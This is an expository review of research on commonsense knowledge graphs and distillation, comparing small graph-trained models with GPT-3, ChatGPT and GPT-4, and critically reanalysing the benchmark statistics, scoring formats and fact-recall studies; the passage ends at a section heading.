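GPT-3 wrote most of ATOMIC-10X, so the graph's errors are only partly random. The random ones come from nucleus sampling, which sometimes selects an unlikely word that leads to a bad tail. A student that decodes greedily would avoid many of those tails, while GPT-3's own answers in the test came from the same sampling procedure that had produced the graph. If the students' answers came from greedy decoding, as in earlier COMET tests, part of the five-point lead is due to the difference in decoding. GPT-3 also makes systematic mistakes. If its most probable tail for some kind of event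 is wrong, voting among its samples only makes the student more consistently wrong. Removing such mistakes takes outside judgment, which the critic supplies. Its effect resembles the condition for two experts, because deleting unacceptable tuples leaves a larger share of the training text on subjects where GPT-3 is reliable.

A student may also be unable to copy all of its teacher's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) showed that a strong student can correct a weak teacher's errors when it can't fit them without making further errors elsewhere. The theory concerns students stronger than their teachers, so it does not apply directly to GPT-2 XL. Still, a model trained for a single pass over 6.5 million tuples has little opportunity to memorize one-off mistakes and much more to learn recurring patterns.

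The student's win over GPT-3 also needs qualifying. The paper describes the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, which is true of Davinci, but the test used Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. The strictly filtered student also benefited from the critic, while GPT-3 did not. The researchers left out a combination of GPT-3 and the critic because the critic might reject every tail for a prompt. They could have had GPT-3 write ten tails and kept the one the critic scored highest, which might well have matched the student's 87.5%. The student's practical advantage is that it gives one good answer immediately, without a large model or a filter.

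### A small model that trains on its own statements

If selection accounts for so much of the improvement, a small model might serve as its own teacher. Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-2 XL in *I2D2*. They wanted generics, short statements that are generally true but allow exceptions, such as "birds can fly", instead of tuples.

They began with 39,000 everyday concepts and goals, and turned them into 1.6 million openings such as "A bicycle has". Left to itself, GPT-2 XL tends to continue with a long or repetitive story, so they used a constrained form of beam search called NeuroLogic Decoding. It looks for the continuation y of an opening x with the highest value of

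P(y | x) − λ Σ_c (1 − c(y))

where c(y) is 1 if the continuation satisfies constraint c and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the penalty for each violation. The constraints allowed at most one function word, such as "in" or "of", and no connectives such as "although", which kept the statements short. They also banned repetition of the concept.

This produced about 16 million statements. A critic model, trained on human labels for about 12,000 of them, removed the false and garbled ones. Bhagavatula and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the remaining statements, had it write a new set, and repeated the process. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58% after one round of fine-tuning and to 62% after two. They expected further rounds to add less.

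Raters judged more than 90% of I2D2's filtered statements valid, compared with 82% for an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 and 76% for GenericsKB, a collection extracted from text. When each system ranked its own statements, average precision was 0.92 for I2D2 and 0.82 for GPT-3.

These figures do not show that GPT-2 XL had become better than GPT-3 at writing statements, because I2D2 ranked its statements with a critic trained on human labels, while GPT-3's were ranked only by its own probabilities, which are a poor guide to truth. Without the critic, GPT-2 XL's best rate was 62%, 20 points below GPT-3's. I2D2 also used GPT-3 to expand its list of concepts and suggest related ones, though not to write any of the statements.

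The original Davinci, which was not trained to follow instructions, produced valid statements only 53.3% of the time. An instruction-trained Curie reached 60.6% despite being smaller, and the instruction-trained Davinci reached 81.9%. Instruction training therefore added more than 28 points at the same model size. Like the small-sample experiments of Da and colleagues, this suggests that large models already have much of the knowledge they seem to lack in such tests, but don't reliably produce it on request.

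### From fixed relations to open questions

ATOMIC-10X kept ATOMIC's list of relations, so a model trained on it can answer only seven kinds of question. In their graph, NovATOMIC, West and colleagues replaced the relation with a question in plain English, so each entry has a context, a question and an answer. They also wanted a public record of what closed commercial models produce. Outsiders cannot inspect those models' training data, but they can search a graph for errors or leaked test questions.

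A version of GPT-3 wrote the contexts for $39.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote ten question-and-answer pairs for each for another $337.16. Together they produced 2.2 million entries for about a fifteenth of the cost of ATOMIC-10X. About 93% of the answers were unique, but many of the most common questions, such as "What time is it?" and "What is the weather like?", had little to do with their contexts.

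They then trained T5-11B to fill in whichever parts of an entry they had hidden. The resulting model, NovaCOMET, can therefore supply a missing question or context as well as an answer. To train a critic, they also had crowdworkers label the plausibility of 20,000 entries, most of them from NovATOMIC.

On prompts from ATOMIC 2020, raters gave NovaCOMET a score of 0.847 out of 1. Flan-T5, which has the same size and architecture but was trained to follow instructions on many tasks, scored 0.757. A version of NovaCOMET trained only on entries that the critic rated at least 99% likely to be plausible scored 0.848, and a version trained with the critic's ratings as part of the input scored 0.861. Each system was tested on 100 prompts, so the lead over Flan-T5 is suggestive and the differences among the versions of NovaCOMET mean little. The scores are rescaled ratings, so they may not be comparable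 with the acceptance rates reported for earlier models.

Filtering added nine points to GPT-2 XL's score in 2021, but here it made almost no difference. One reason may be that the newer models wrote fewer implausible entries, since more than half of the graph passed the 99% threshold. If so, human selection helps less as the model writing the graph improves, at least for questions on which that model is already reliable.

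### Selection with and without people

People contributed much less to ATOMIC-10X than to ATOMIC 2020, but they contributed at every stage. They wrote the 100 seed events, the examples for each relation and the prompts, and they judged 10,000 tuples to train the critic. Each judgment was a yes or a no, so together they carried at most about 1.25 kilobytes of information. The rest of the critic's ability came from RoBERTa's pretraining and its earlier training on sentence pairs. The human judgments directed knowledge that the models already had, much as the 69 tuples did for T5.

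Other research on machine-written training data also suggests that selection matters. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that verifying and selecting the data prevents this. In the simplified setting of linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtered data can either improve or harm a model, depending on its quantity, how biased the verifier is and how strictly it filters.

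The verifier does not have to be trained on human labels. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3 models answer mathematics, science and programming questions and check their own answers, then trained the models on the answers that passed. An answer had to pass every run of three types of check, each repeated up to five times. The four-billion-parameter model improved by 10.0 and 6.7 points on two mathematics competitions. In programming, it improved when trained on filtered answers but got worse when trained on unfiltered ones.

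A verifier can also discard too much. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns that when models write both the programs and the tests, only solutions that pass those tests are kept, so correct but unusual ones may be lost. It cites a comparison in which filtering by machine-written tests brought no improvement.

Common sense is harder for a model to check by itself than mathematics. A model can rework a calculation by another route, but no calculation can show that a landlord's ban might stop someone from adopting a cat. People have to judge whether such a claim is plausible, and they disagree. When West and colleagues had three raters judge the same 200 entries, agreement on Fleiss' kappa was only 0.317. The team's critic, like the one for ATOMIC-10X, learned from one rater per entry, so it reflects what seemed plausible to individual raters.

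### Cultural knowledge from GPT-4o

The problem of whose judgment counts is most obvious when common sense differs between countries. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, write a graph of everyday customs in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. The graph covers 65 subjects, from breakfast to inheritance. Each tuple links an action to what the person or others do next, what the action requires, or what effect it has.

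For each subject, GPT-4o wrote an initial set of tuples. In three further rounds, it broke some of them into smaller steps and added what might happen afterwards, so that the tuples formed chains. Tonga and colleagues did this once in English and once in each country's main language, and obtained 37,363 tuples in English and 16,709 in the other four languages. Two native speakers per country, rather than a critic, judged samples for whether the tuples were correct and specific to the culture, and whether the chains made sense.

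| Country | Language of the graph | Correct | Specific to the culture | Coherent chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| China | English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| China | Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Egypt | English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% |
| Japan | English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% |
| Japan | Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
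| Indonesia | English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% |

The English tuples were more often correct for all four countries. The largest gap was for Egypt, where the judges considered 56.9% of the English tuples specific to Egyptian culture but only 13.4% of the Arabic ones. GPT-4o evidently had a good deal of information about Egyptian customs, which a test in Arabic alone would have greatly underestimated.

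Tonga and colleagues then tested whether the graph could help twelve smaller models, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They searched the graph for relevant tuples or chains and added them to the prompt, without training the models on the graph. On multiple-choice questions about Indonesian culture, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and by 1.2 points at best. On questions about Arab culture, the average change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.5.

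Individual models varied widely around those averages. With Arabic tuples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on the Arab questions, while the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Several other models stayed near 33%, the score for guessing among three options, so it is impossible to tell from this test whether the added knowledge was useful to them. Tuples in the local language produced the best average on both sets of questions, although judges had rated most of them below the English ones. The local-language tuples may have helped more because the questions were about local life and came originally from speakers of those languages.

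The gains were clearer when three of the models wrote short stories in English set in China, Indonesia or Egypt. Adding a chain from the graph raised the judges' ratings of cultural relevance in all nine combinations of model and country, by 0.3 to 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. The effect was uneven for stories in the local languages. Llama's Indonesian stories improved most, from 4.7 to 6.3, but its Arabic stories did not improve.

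## Chat models compared with small models trained on graphs

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers again compared a large model with small models trained on graphs. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, so it was less likely than GPT-3 to misinterpret a prompt. The researchers tested the models on completing commonsense statements, as in 2020, and on answering multiple-choice questions.

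### Completing statements

*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gave ChatGPT heads and relations from the ATOMIC 2020 test set and asked it to complete each statement in a few words. The paper compared ChatGPT with GPT-2 XL and with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Graduate students with experience in commonsense reasoning judged 200 completions from each system, with two students voting on each completion. A completion was accepted only if both approved.

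| Model | Preparation | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | trained on ATOMIC 2020 | 76.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | trained on the CANDLE graph, then ATOMIC 2020 | 78.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | five examples in the prompt | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | trained on ATOMIC 2020 | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | trained on the CANDLE graph, then ATOMIC 2020 | 79.5% |
| ChatGPT | no examples | 78.5% |
| ChatGPT | five examples in the prompt | 81.0% |
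| ChatGPT | asked to reason before answering | 64.0% |

ChatGPT with five examples has the highest acceptance rate, 81.0%, but 200 completions per model are too few to separate it from the best small models. The standard error of an acceptance rate p measured on n completions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.8 points for ChatGPT and 3.0 points for GPT-2 XL trained on ATOMIC 2020, which scores 76.5%. The standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.0²), or 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for ChatGPT's 4.5-point lead runs from −3.5 to 12.5 points. Its lead over the best Llama model is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 4.0. Establishing a true lead of 4.5 points would take about 630 completions from each model.

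Several larger differences are statistically significant. Training on ATOMIC 2020 raised GPT-2 XL's score by 62 points. With five examples each, ChatGPT beat Llama by 15.5 points. Training on both graphs put Llama 14 points above its five-example score, but the 8.5-point gain from training on ATOMIC 2020 alone falls just short of significance. ChatGPT scored 17 points lower when it had to reason first. The data are consistent with a tie between ChatGPT and a trained model of 1.5 billion parameters, but they don't rule out a sizeable lead for ChatGPT.

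The best small models were trained partly on data that ChatGPT helped generate. To make the CANDLE graph, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT replace part of an ATOMIC head with a general concept, then had Llama 2 13B replace the concept with a new instance. In the tuple where PersonX enjoys drinking in a bar and feels relaxed, for example, "bar" became "social gathering place" and then "beer festival". The reasoning, which Wang, Fang and colleagues explained in *CAT* (2023), is that somebody who knows that singing relaxes people can infer the same about meditation by treating both as relaxing events. The procedure produced 6.18 million new tuples, of which a critic kept 2.2 million, and experts accepted 94.5% of a sample. Adding these tuples raised GPT-2 XL's score by 2 points and Llama's by 5.5, but both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

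The comparison also leaves out the small model that won in 2020, COMET from BART, which had scored 12 points higher than COMET from GPT-2 XL.

### One model in three studies

Raters in three studies have now judged GPT-2 XL before and after training on ATOMIC 2020, with quite different results.

| Study | Prompts judged | Relations covered | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues (2020) | 5,000 | 23 | 36.6% | 72.5% | 35.9 |
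| *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) | 1,000 | 7 | 45.1% | 81.5% | 36.4 |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | 200 | 23 | 14.5% | 76.5% | 62.0 |

Both scores rose by about nine points between 2020 and 2021, and the gain from training stayed the same. Easier relations or more lenient raters would produce this pattern. The samples are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The 2024 study differs mainly in the untrained model's score. Its voting rule is stricter, which matters most for borderline statements. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of approving a vague completion, at least two of three raters will approve it 65% of the time, but two out of two will do so only 36% of the time. For a clear statement that each rater has a 95% chance of approving, those rates are 99% and 90%. An untrained model that rambles will produce many borderline statements, so the stricter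 rule should lower its score more than the trained model's. Expert raters may also be less forgiving of garbled text than crowdworkers. The trained model scored four points higher than in 2020 despite the stricter rule, but with 200 statements that could easily be chance.

Because of these shifts, the difference between GPT-3's 73.0% in 2020 and ChatGPT's 81.0% in 2024 is not a reliable measure of progress. It is safer to compare each large model with the trained GPT-2 XL from the same study. GPT-3 was half a point ahead of it in 2020, the smaller Curie version was eight points behind it in 2021, and ChatGPT was 4.5 points ahead of it in 2024, give or take eight points. The published ratings do not show that large models improved relative to a graph-trained model on this task between 2020 and 2023, but they are too imprecise to detect a moderate gain.

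### Turning a graph into practice questions

A model that completes tuples cannot directly take a multiple-choice test. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) solved this by converting tuples into practice questions. The head and relation become the question, the tail becomes the right answer, and tails from two unrelated tuples become the wrong answers. They called the evaluation zero-shot because the model never trains on questions from the benchmark, although it trains on hundreds of thousands of questions made from a graph.

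One of their questions came from an ATOMIC tuple about a person who "takes the fifth", or refuses to answer questions that could incriminate them. The program replaced PersonX with a random name, so the question begins "Robin takes the fifth. As a result, Robin wanted to". The right answer is "withhold information", and the wrong ones are "go to the cinema" and "hear what they think". Each wrong answer must be the tail of a tuple with the same relation, so that it describes something a person might want. That tuple's head must share no important words with the question, and the graph must not list the wrong answer as another correct one.

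The model scores each option by how surprising the whole sentence is. For a sentence T of n tokens, the program hides one token at a time and averages the results:

S(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | all the other tokens)

The model chooses the option with the lowest score. Training uses a ranking loss, which penalizes the model unless the right answer beats every wrong one by at least a margin η. With m options, the loss is

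L = (1/m) Σ max(0, η + S_right − S_wrong)

where the sum runs over the wrong options. Ma and colleagues print the two scores with the opposite signs, as does *CAR* (2023), a later method that adds abstracted tuples, but the version here is the one that fits their rule that the lowest score wins.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the untrained model gives the right answer, "withhold information", a score of 2.0, "go to the cinema" 1.8 and "hear what they think" 3.5. The model would choose the cinema, which has the lowest score. The cinema answer adds 1 + 2.0 − 1.8 = 1.2 to the sum, and "hear what they think" adds nothing because its score is more than 1 above the right answer's. The loss is 1.2/3, or 0.4, and training adjusts the weights to make the right sentence less surprising and the cinema sentence more surprising. If the scores become 1.2, 2.6 and 3.4, the loss is zero and this question no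 longer changes the weights.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues helps to separate the effect of knowledge from that of practice at choosing answers. They trained RoBERTa-large to predict hidden words in ATOMIC questions joined to their right answers. This training used the same true statements as the ranking method, but without false ones to rank them against. The average score over five benchmarks was 56.6% before training, 56.4% after training on plain text and 66.0% after training with the ranking loss. On CommonsenseQA, one of the five, the corresponding scores were 45.0%, 43.8% and 64.2%. Most of the benefit of the graph therefore came from practice in telling a sensible answer from a random one.

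The graph's content mattered when it matched the content of the test. SocialIQA, a benchmark about social situations, draws those situations from ATOMIC. RoBERTa scored 63.1% on it after training on ATOMIC questions, and 54.8% after training on questions from ConceptNet, the dictionary database WordNet and the fact database Wikidata. On CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet, RoBERTa scored almost four points higher after training on the second set.

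The practice questions vary in quality. One asks what a person can do and offers "cost several thousand dollars", "expressing boredom" and "check snow level", all of which Ma and colleagues considered valid. Researchers who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answer only about 80% of the time. Attempts to keep only the difficult questions backfired, since many were difficult because an option marked wrong was also right.

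### Five multiple-choice benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used this method to train DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 435 million parameters, on questions from ATOMIC and the CANDLE graph. They tested it on five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, Abductive NLI (choosing the event that best explains how a story got from its beginning to its end), PIQA (choosing how to accomplish a physical task), and WinoGrande (choosing which of two people or things a sentence refers to). The May 2023 version of ChatGPT took the same tests with all the answer options shown. Its best results came from writing out its reasoning several times and giving the most common answer.

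| Benchmark | Options | DeBERTa, untrained | DeBERTa, graph-trained | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, best prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | 2 | 59.9% | 81.2% | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 25.4% | 69.9% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| PIQA | 2 | 44.8% | 80.3% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 47.8% | 65.9% | 69.5% | 69.7% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50.3% | 78.3% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Published average | | 45.6% | 74.9% | 70.2% | 72.9% |

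The small model's average is two points above ChatGPT's best. (Its five scores average 75.1%, slightly higher than the published figure.) The benchmarks have 7,812 questions in total, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead.

The lead in the average score comes entirely from Abductive NLI and WinoGrande. ChatGPT with its best prompting was ahead on the other three benchmarks, including the two that derive from commonsense graphs, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, where graph training should help most.

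WinoGrande is also where the seed model matters most. Training on the same ATOMIC questions brought DeBERTa to 76.0% and RoBERTa only to 59.2%, so the graph cannot be the main reason for DeBERTa's high score. DeBERTa's score is also unstable. In *QADYNAMICS* (2023), it scored 75.5% on WinoGrande when trained on a random third of a set of questions from five sources, 64.2% when trained on a random half, and 75.4% when trained on the full set. The run with half the questions averaged 69.8% over the five benchmarks, which would have put it behind ChatGPT. A two-point lead from one training procedure is therefore weak evidence that either system has better common sense.

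Training on a third of the questions gave almost the same average as training on all of them, 72.7% against 73.0%. As with Da and colleagues' 69 tuples, a fraction of the graph produced nearly all of the benefit. The untrained score is also a poor baseline, because DeBERTa's 44.8% on PIQA is below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the scoring method did not work properly before training, and that part of the 29-point rise in the average came from correcting how the model scores answers.

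### The GPT-4 score

In the same table of Wang and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 averages 65.0%, five points below ChatGPT, an older and weaker model. The low average is largely due to GPT-4's score of 43.0% on CommonsenseQA, where ChatGPT scored 74.5%. The most likely reason for this difference is that the two models were evaluated on different tests.

Wang and colleagues took some of their scores for OpenAI models from the NovaCOMET paper, where West and colleagues had taken their GPT-4 scores from *Vera* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues turned each option into a separate statement and asked the chat model whether it was correct, yes or no. OpenAI's interface did not reveal the probabilities behind the answer, so each statement scored 1 or 0. When the model approved several options, they broke the tie with a small random number. They warned that this method could underestimate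 both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The damage can be large when there are five options. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a man at the gym is trying to build muscle on, and its options include "arm", "human body" and "body of animal". A model that is given them one at a time could reasonably approve all three. If a model always approves the right answer but also approves each of the four wrong ones 45% of the time, it will get only about 42% of questions right after random tie-breaking. The small models in these comparisons also score options separately, but their scores are continuous, so ties are very rare.

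ChatGPT took four of the benchmarks in both formats, which provides a check.

| Benchmark | Options | ChatGPT, yes or no | ChatGPT, multiple choice | GPT-4 as published in *CANDLE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 39.6% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 52.2% | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| PIQA | 2 | 67.4% | 75.1% | 73.0% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 61.3% | 62.8% | 77.0% |

ChatGPT scored 35 points lower in the yes-or-no format with five options, 17 points lower with three, and at most eight points lower with two, which is the pattern that ties would produce. GPT-4's scores are higher than ChatGPT's yes-or-no scores on all four benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' results, where both models answered in the yes-or-no format, GPT-4 scored 7 to 16 points higher than ChatGPT on each of three groups of benchmarks. GPT-4's published scores are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of only about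 100 questions. The 65.0% is therefore not evidence that a small graph-trained model had better common sense than GPT-4.

The same problem affects the main result for Vera itself, a model with about 5 billion parameters that rates how plausible a statement is. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 6 million statements from ATOMIC 2020 and GenericsKB, and then on 400,000 from 19 question sets. On benchmarks whose training questions it had not seen, Vera scored 81.7% and 83.4%, compared with 77.4% and 70.3% for GPT-4, but much of that lead could come from the format.

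Vera gives better evidence for the narrower claim that graph statements can still help a model that also trains on many human-written questions. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered its performance on all groups of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also collected 27 commonsense errors that people had reported from ChatGPT in early 2023, such as the claim that a marble would sink in mercury because it is less dense, and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 20 of the 27 errors and wrongly flagged two of the corrections. The errors were chosen because ChatGPT had made them, so the test shows that a small model can be a useful checker, but not that it makes fewer errors overall.

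### Leaked questions and doubtful answers

The benchmarks have become less informative. Researchers usually test on the validation questions because the official test answers are not public. Anyone can download the validation questions with their answers, so they may be in the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web. Outsiders cannot check this for closed models such as ChatGPT, but Liu and colleagues list all five of the benchmarks above among the training data of Flan-T5, an open model.

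If a large model saw benchmark questions in pretraining, it could reproduce them in a graph, and a small model trained on that graph could then learn them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Llama 2 had seen some of the benchmarks in pretraining, so they compared the CANDLE graph with the test questions. About 5% of the material for the CommonsenseQA comparison had a similarity score above 0.5, and the average was 0.31. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a similarity score can miss a reworded question, and the check doesn't show whether ChatGPT had seen the benchmarks in training.

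Large models also score close to the maximum on some tests. SemEval Task 4, a 2020 contest, asked which of two statements goes against common sense, such as one about putting a turkey into the fridge and one about putting an elephant there. The winning system, a fine-tuned model that drew on tuples from ConceptNet, scored 97.0%. Alfugaha and AL-Smadi (2025), in *Zero-Shot Commonsense Validation and Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave the 1,000 test items to Llama 3 70B without examples or fine-tuning, and it scored 98.4%. People scored 99.1%. The general model did slightly better than the specialized one with access to a graph, and the test has little room left to measure further progress.

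In the second part of the contest, systems had to choose which of three reasons explained why a statement was wrong. Llama scored 93.4%, while the best 2020 system, which also used ConceptNet, scored 95.0%. Alfugaha and AL-Smadi concluded that large models still struggle with causal reasoning. But the gap is only 16 questions, and some official answers are hard to defend. For the false statement "There are four years each season", the official reason is that a year can be divided into four seasons. Llama chose "A season is shorter than a year", which is at least as good. A system trained on thousands of the contest's questions can learn which kind of reason the question writers preferred.

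The first part has similar flaws. Llama made 16 errors in it. Alfugaha and AL-Smadi print three of the items that models commonly missed. By the official answers to two of them, a cat pouncing on a rabbit goes against common sense but a dog doing so does not, and "Toads are not made of wood" is the absurd statement in its pair. When the best models make so few errors, a few bad labels can determine their ranking.

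### Small models with a graph in the prompt

More recent work has tested whether small models can use graph knowledge supplied to them without being trained on it. Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on puzzles where the model reads a short story about a family and must work out how two members are related. The graph lists the relationships in the story, such as who is whose daughter.

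Adding correct facts from the graph to the prompt improved accuracy only slightly. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 16.1% with the story alone to 20.8% with the facts added, and Gemma 3 1B rose from 7.5% to 8.2%. A hint containing the correct answer raised Llama to 62.8%, but it still failed on more than a third of the puzzles. When Gemma 3 4B had to extract the facts from the story on its own, its accuracy fell from 13.5% to 1.6% because it relied on facts it had extracted incorrectly.

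Kelesis and colleagues also trained a separate graph network, a program that works directly on the links between people, to predict the missing relationship. It solved 60.7% of the puzzles from correct facts, far more than any of the language models did with the same facts. From the extracted facts it solved 24.9%, and its hints raised the language models' scores to between 12.6% and 20.3%. The benefit of a graph depended on the accuracy of its facts and on a component trained to combine them. These puzzles test deduction more than common sense, but they show that adding true tuples to a prompt helps less than training a model to use them.

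### A perfect score on compass directions

Training a small model on a narrow set of statements can produce results that look like knowledge but are not. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Gemma 3 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. The benchmark has 5,760 questions built from six templates. A typical question asks in which direction a lake lies if you are walking south along its east shore, and the correct answer is west.

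Before training, the model got 4.4% right, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions, mostly because it repeated a direction from the question. After training on about 78% of the questions, it scored 100%. Andreakis and colleagues also reached 100% with a more varied set of practice sentences, which they extended each time the model failed on a template. The best large model in an earlier evaluation, OpenAI's o1, had scored 92%. Taken alone, these scores suggest that a tiny specialized model understands directions better than a very large one.

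To find out what the model had learned, they trained it on the lake template alone. It was nearly perfect on three other templates about lakes, parks and roads, but got every question wrong on the two about islands, where somebody walks along the east shore and has to say where the sea is. The sea is to the east, but the model answered west. It had learned to give the opposite of the shore's direction, which is right for a lake but wrong for the sea around an island.

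Other versions of the experiment showed the limits more precisely. The model scored 100% on questions containing certain verbs or the subject "She is" even when these were left out of the training questions. When north-east and south-west were left out, it answered only a third of the questions about those directions correctly. On StepGame, a different test of spatial relations, the models trained on the benchmark's questions scored between 12.7% and 14.9%, about the same as the 14.2% before training. The training also made them slightly worse at PIQA, where their scores fell by between 2 and 7 points. Andreakis and colleagues trained each version only once, but results of 0% and 100% leave little doubt about the pattern.

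A relation in a commonsense graph is also a kind of template. The usual test of a knowledge model changes the head and keeps the relation, much as the directions test changed the verb and kept the template. The Gemma model passed the directions test perfectly but misunderstood islands. The parallel is limited because eight directions and one rule are enough to answer every lake question, whereas no short rule leads from adopting a cat to an allergy, so COMET must draw on broader information from pretraining. But COMET's acceptance rate on held-out heads doesn't measure how much of its success depends on familiar relations. Experiments by Wang, Ilievski and colleagues in 2021 suggest that much of it does, because training on a graph failed to transfer to new relations.

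## Facts that large models hold but fail to state

A researcher has to ask about the same fact in several ways, including at least one that makes recall as easy as possible, to tell whether a model lacks the fact or holds it but cannot produce it. If the model succeeds only with that help, it holds the fact but has trouble retrieving it. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models this way with facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models held nearly all the facts but often failed to state them.

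### Separate tests for encoding and recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts with ten questions each. An automated pipeline built around Gemini 2.5 Pro sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages, selected facts that have one stable answer and are hard to guess, and used web searches to discard ambiguous questions.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded a fact. One gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and asks it to continue. The other replaces the last sentence of that passage with a direct question, because a chat model may continue the passage sensibly without stating the fact. Both recreate the setting in which the model probably encountered the fact in pretraining.

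Four questions test recall without the passage. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two would ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two would ask which band played its first gig there. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

Each model answered every question eight times. A model counted as having encoded a fact if most of its answers were correct on at least one encoding question, and as able to recall the fact if most were correct on each of the four recall questions. The models answered the recall questions both immediately and with thinking, which means writing out intermediate reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues did not allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model can sometimes work out a fact it has not stored. The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

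| Profile | Encoded | Recalled immediately | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

### What the 13 models held and recalled

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them, and with thinking they still failed on 11% to 12%. Most of their errors were therefore on facts they could produce when given the original passage.

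Across the four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common over the same range, peaking at 40% without thinking and 33% with it. A model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest Gemma had encoded just 15% of them. Many of the larger models' recall failures were on facts that the smaller models had not encoded, so the increase does not mean that larger models are worse at recall.

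The size of the gap between encoding and recall depends partly on how the two are defined. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question about a fact would pass at least one of two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Those figures are close to the published ones, even though every question is equally difficult for this hypothetical model. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so the definitions must have a smaller effect in practice. They also cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded even when only the questions in the original direction counted.

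The passage might also give the answer away, and the encoding test would then overstate what models hold. This seems uncommon, since the smallest Gemma failed on 85% of the facts even with the same passages. A larger model, however, would be better at inferring an answer from context.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was much worse for facts from little-read pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly encoded but hard to recall, whereas earlier researchers had usually blamed errors about them on a lack of capacity.

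That conclusion holds for the number of errors, since recall failures far outnumber encoding failures in both groups. It is less clear that rarity affects recall more than encoding. The encoding test was so easy for Gemini 3 Pro that its scores had little room to differ, yet its encoding failure rate was still eleven times as high for rare facts (5.5% against 0.5%). Its recall failure rate was only about 2.4 times as high for rare facts.

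The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it. The difference disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that models know the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a model that has to choose which band first played at the Boardwalk can still use the familiar direction, by recalling where each band on the list first played. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the model holds the fact, but not that it has stored a link from the club to the band.

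In 104 statistical comparisons, scores did not differ significantly between questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text and more naturally worded ones. These tests compared overall scores, so a model could still answer one wording and miss the other for a particular fact, as long as the misses on each wording balanced out.

### What thinking recovers

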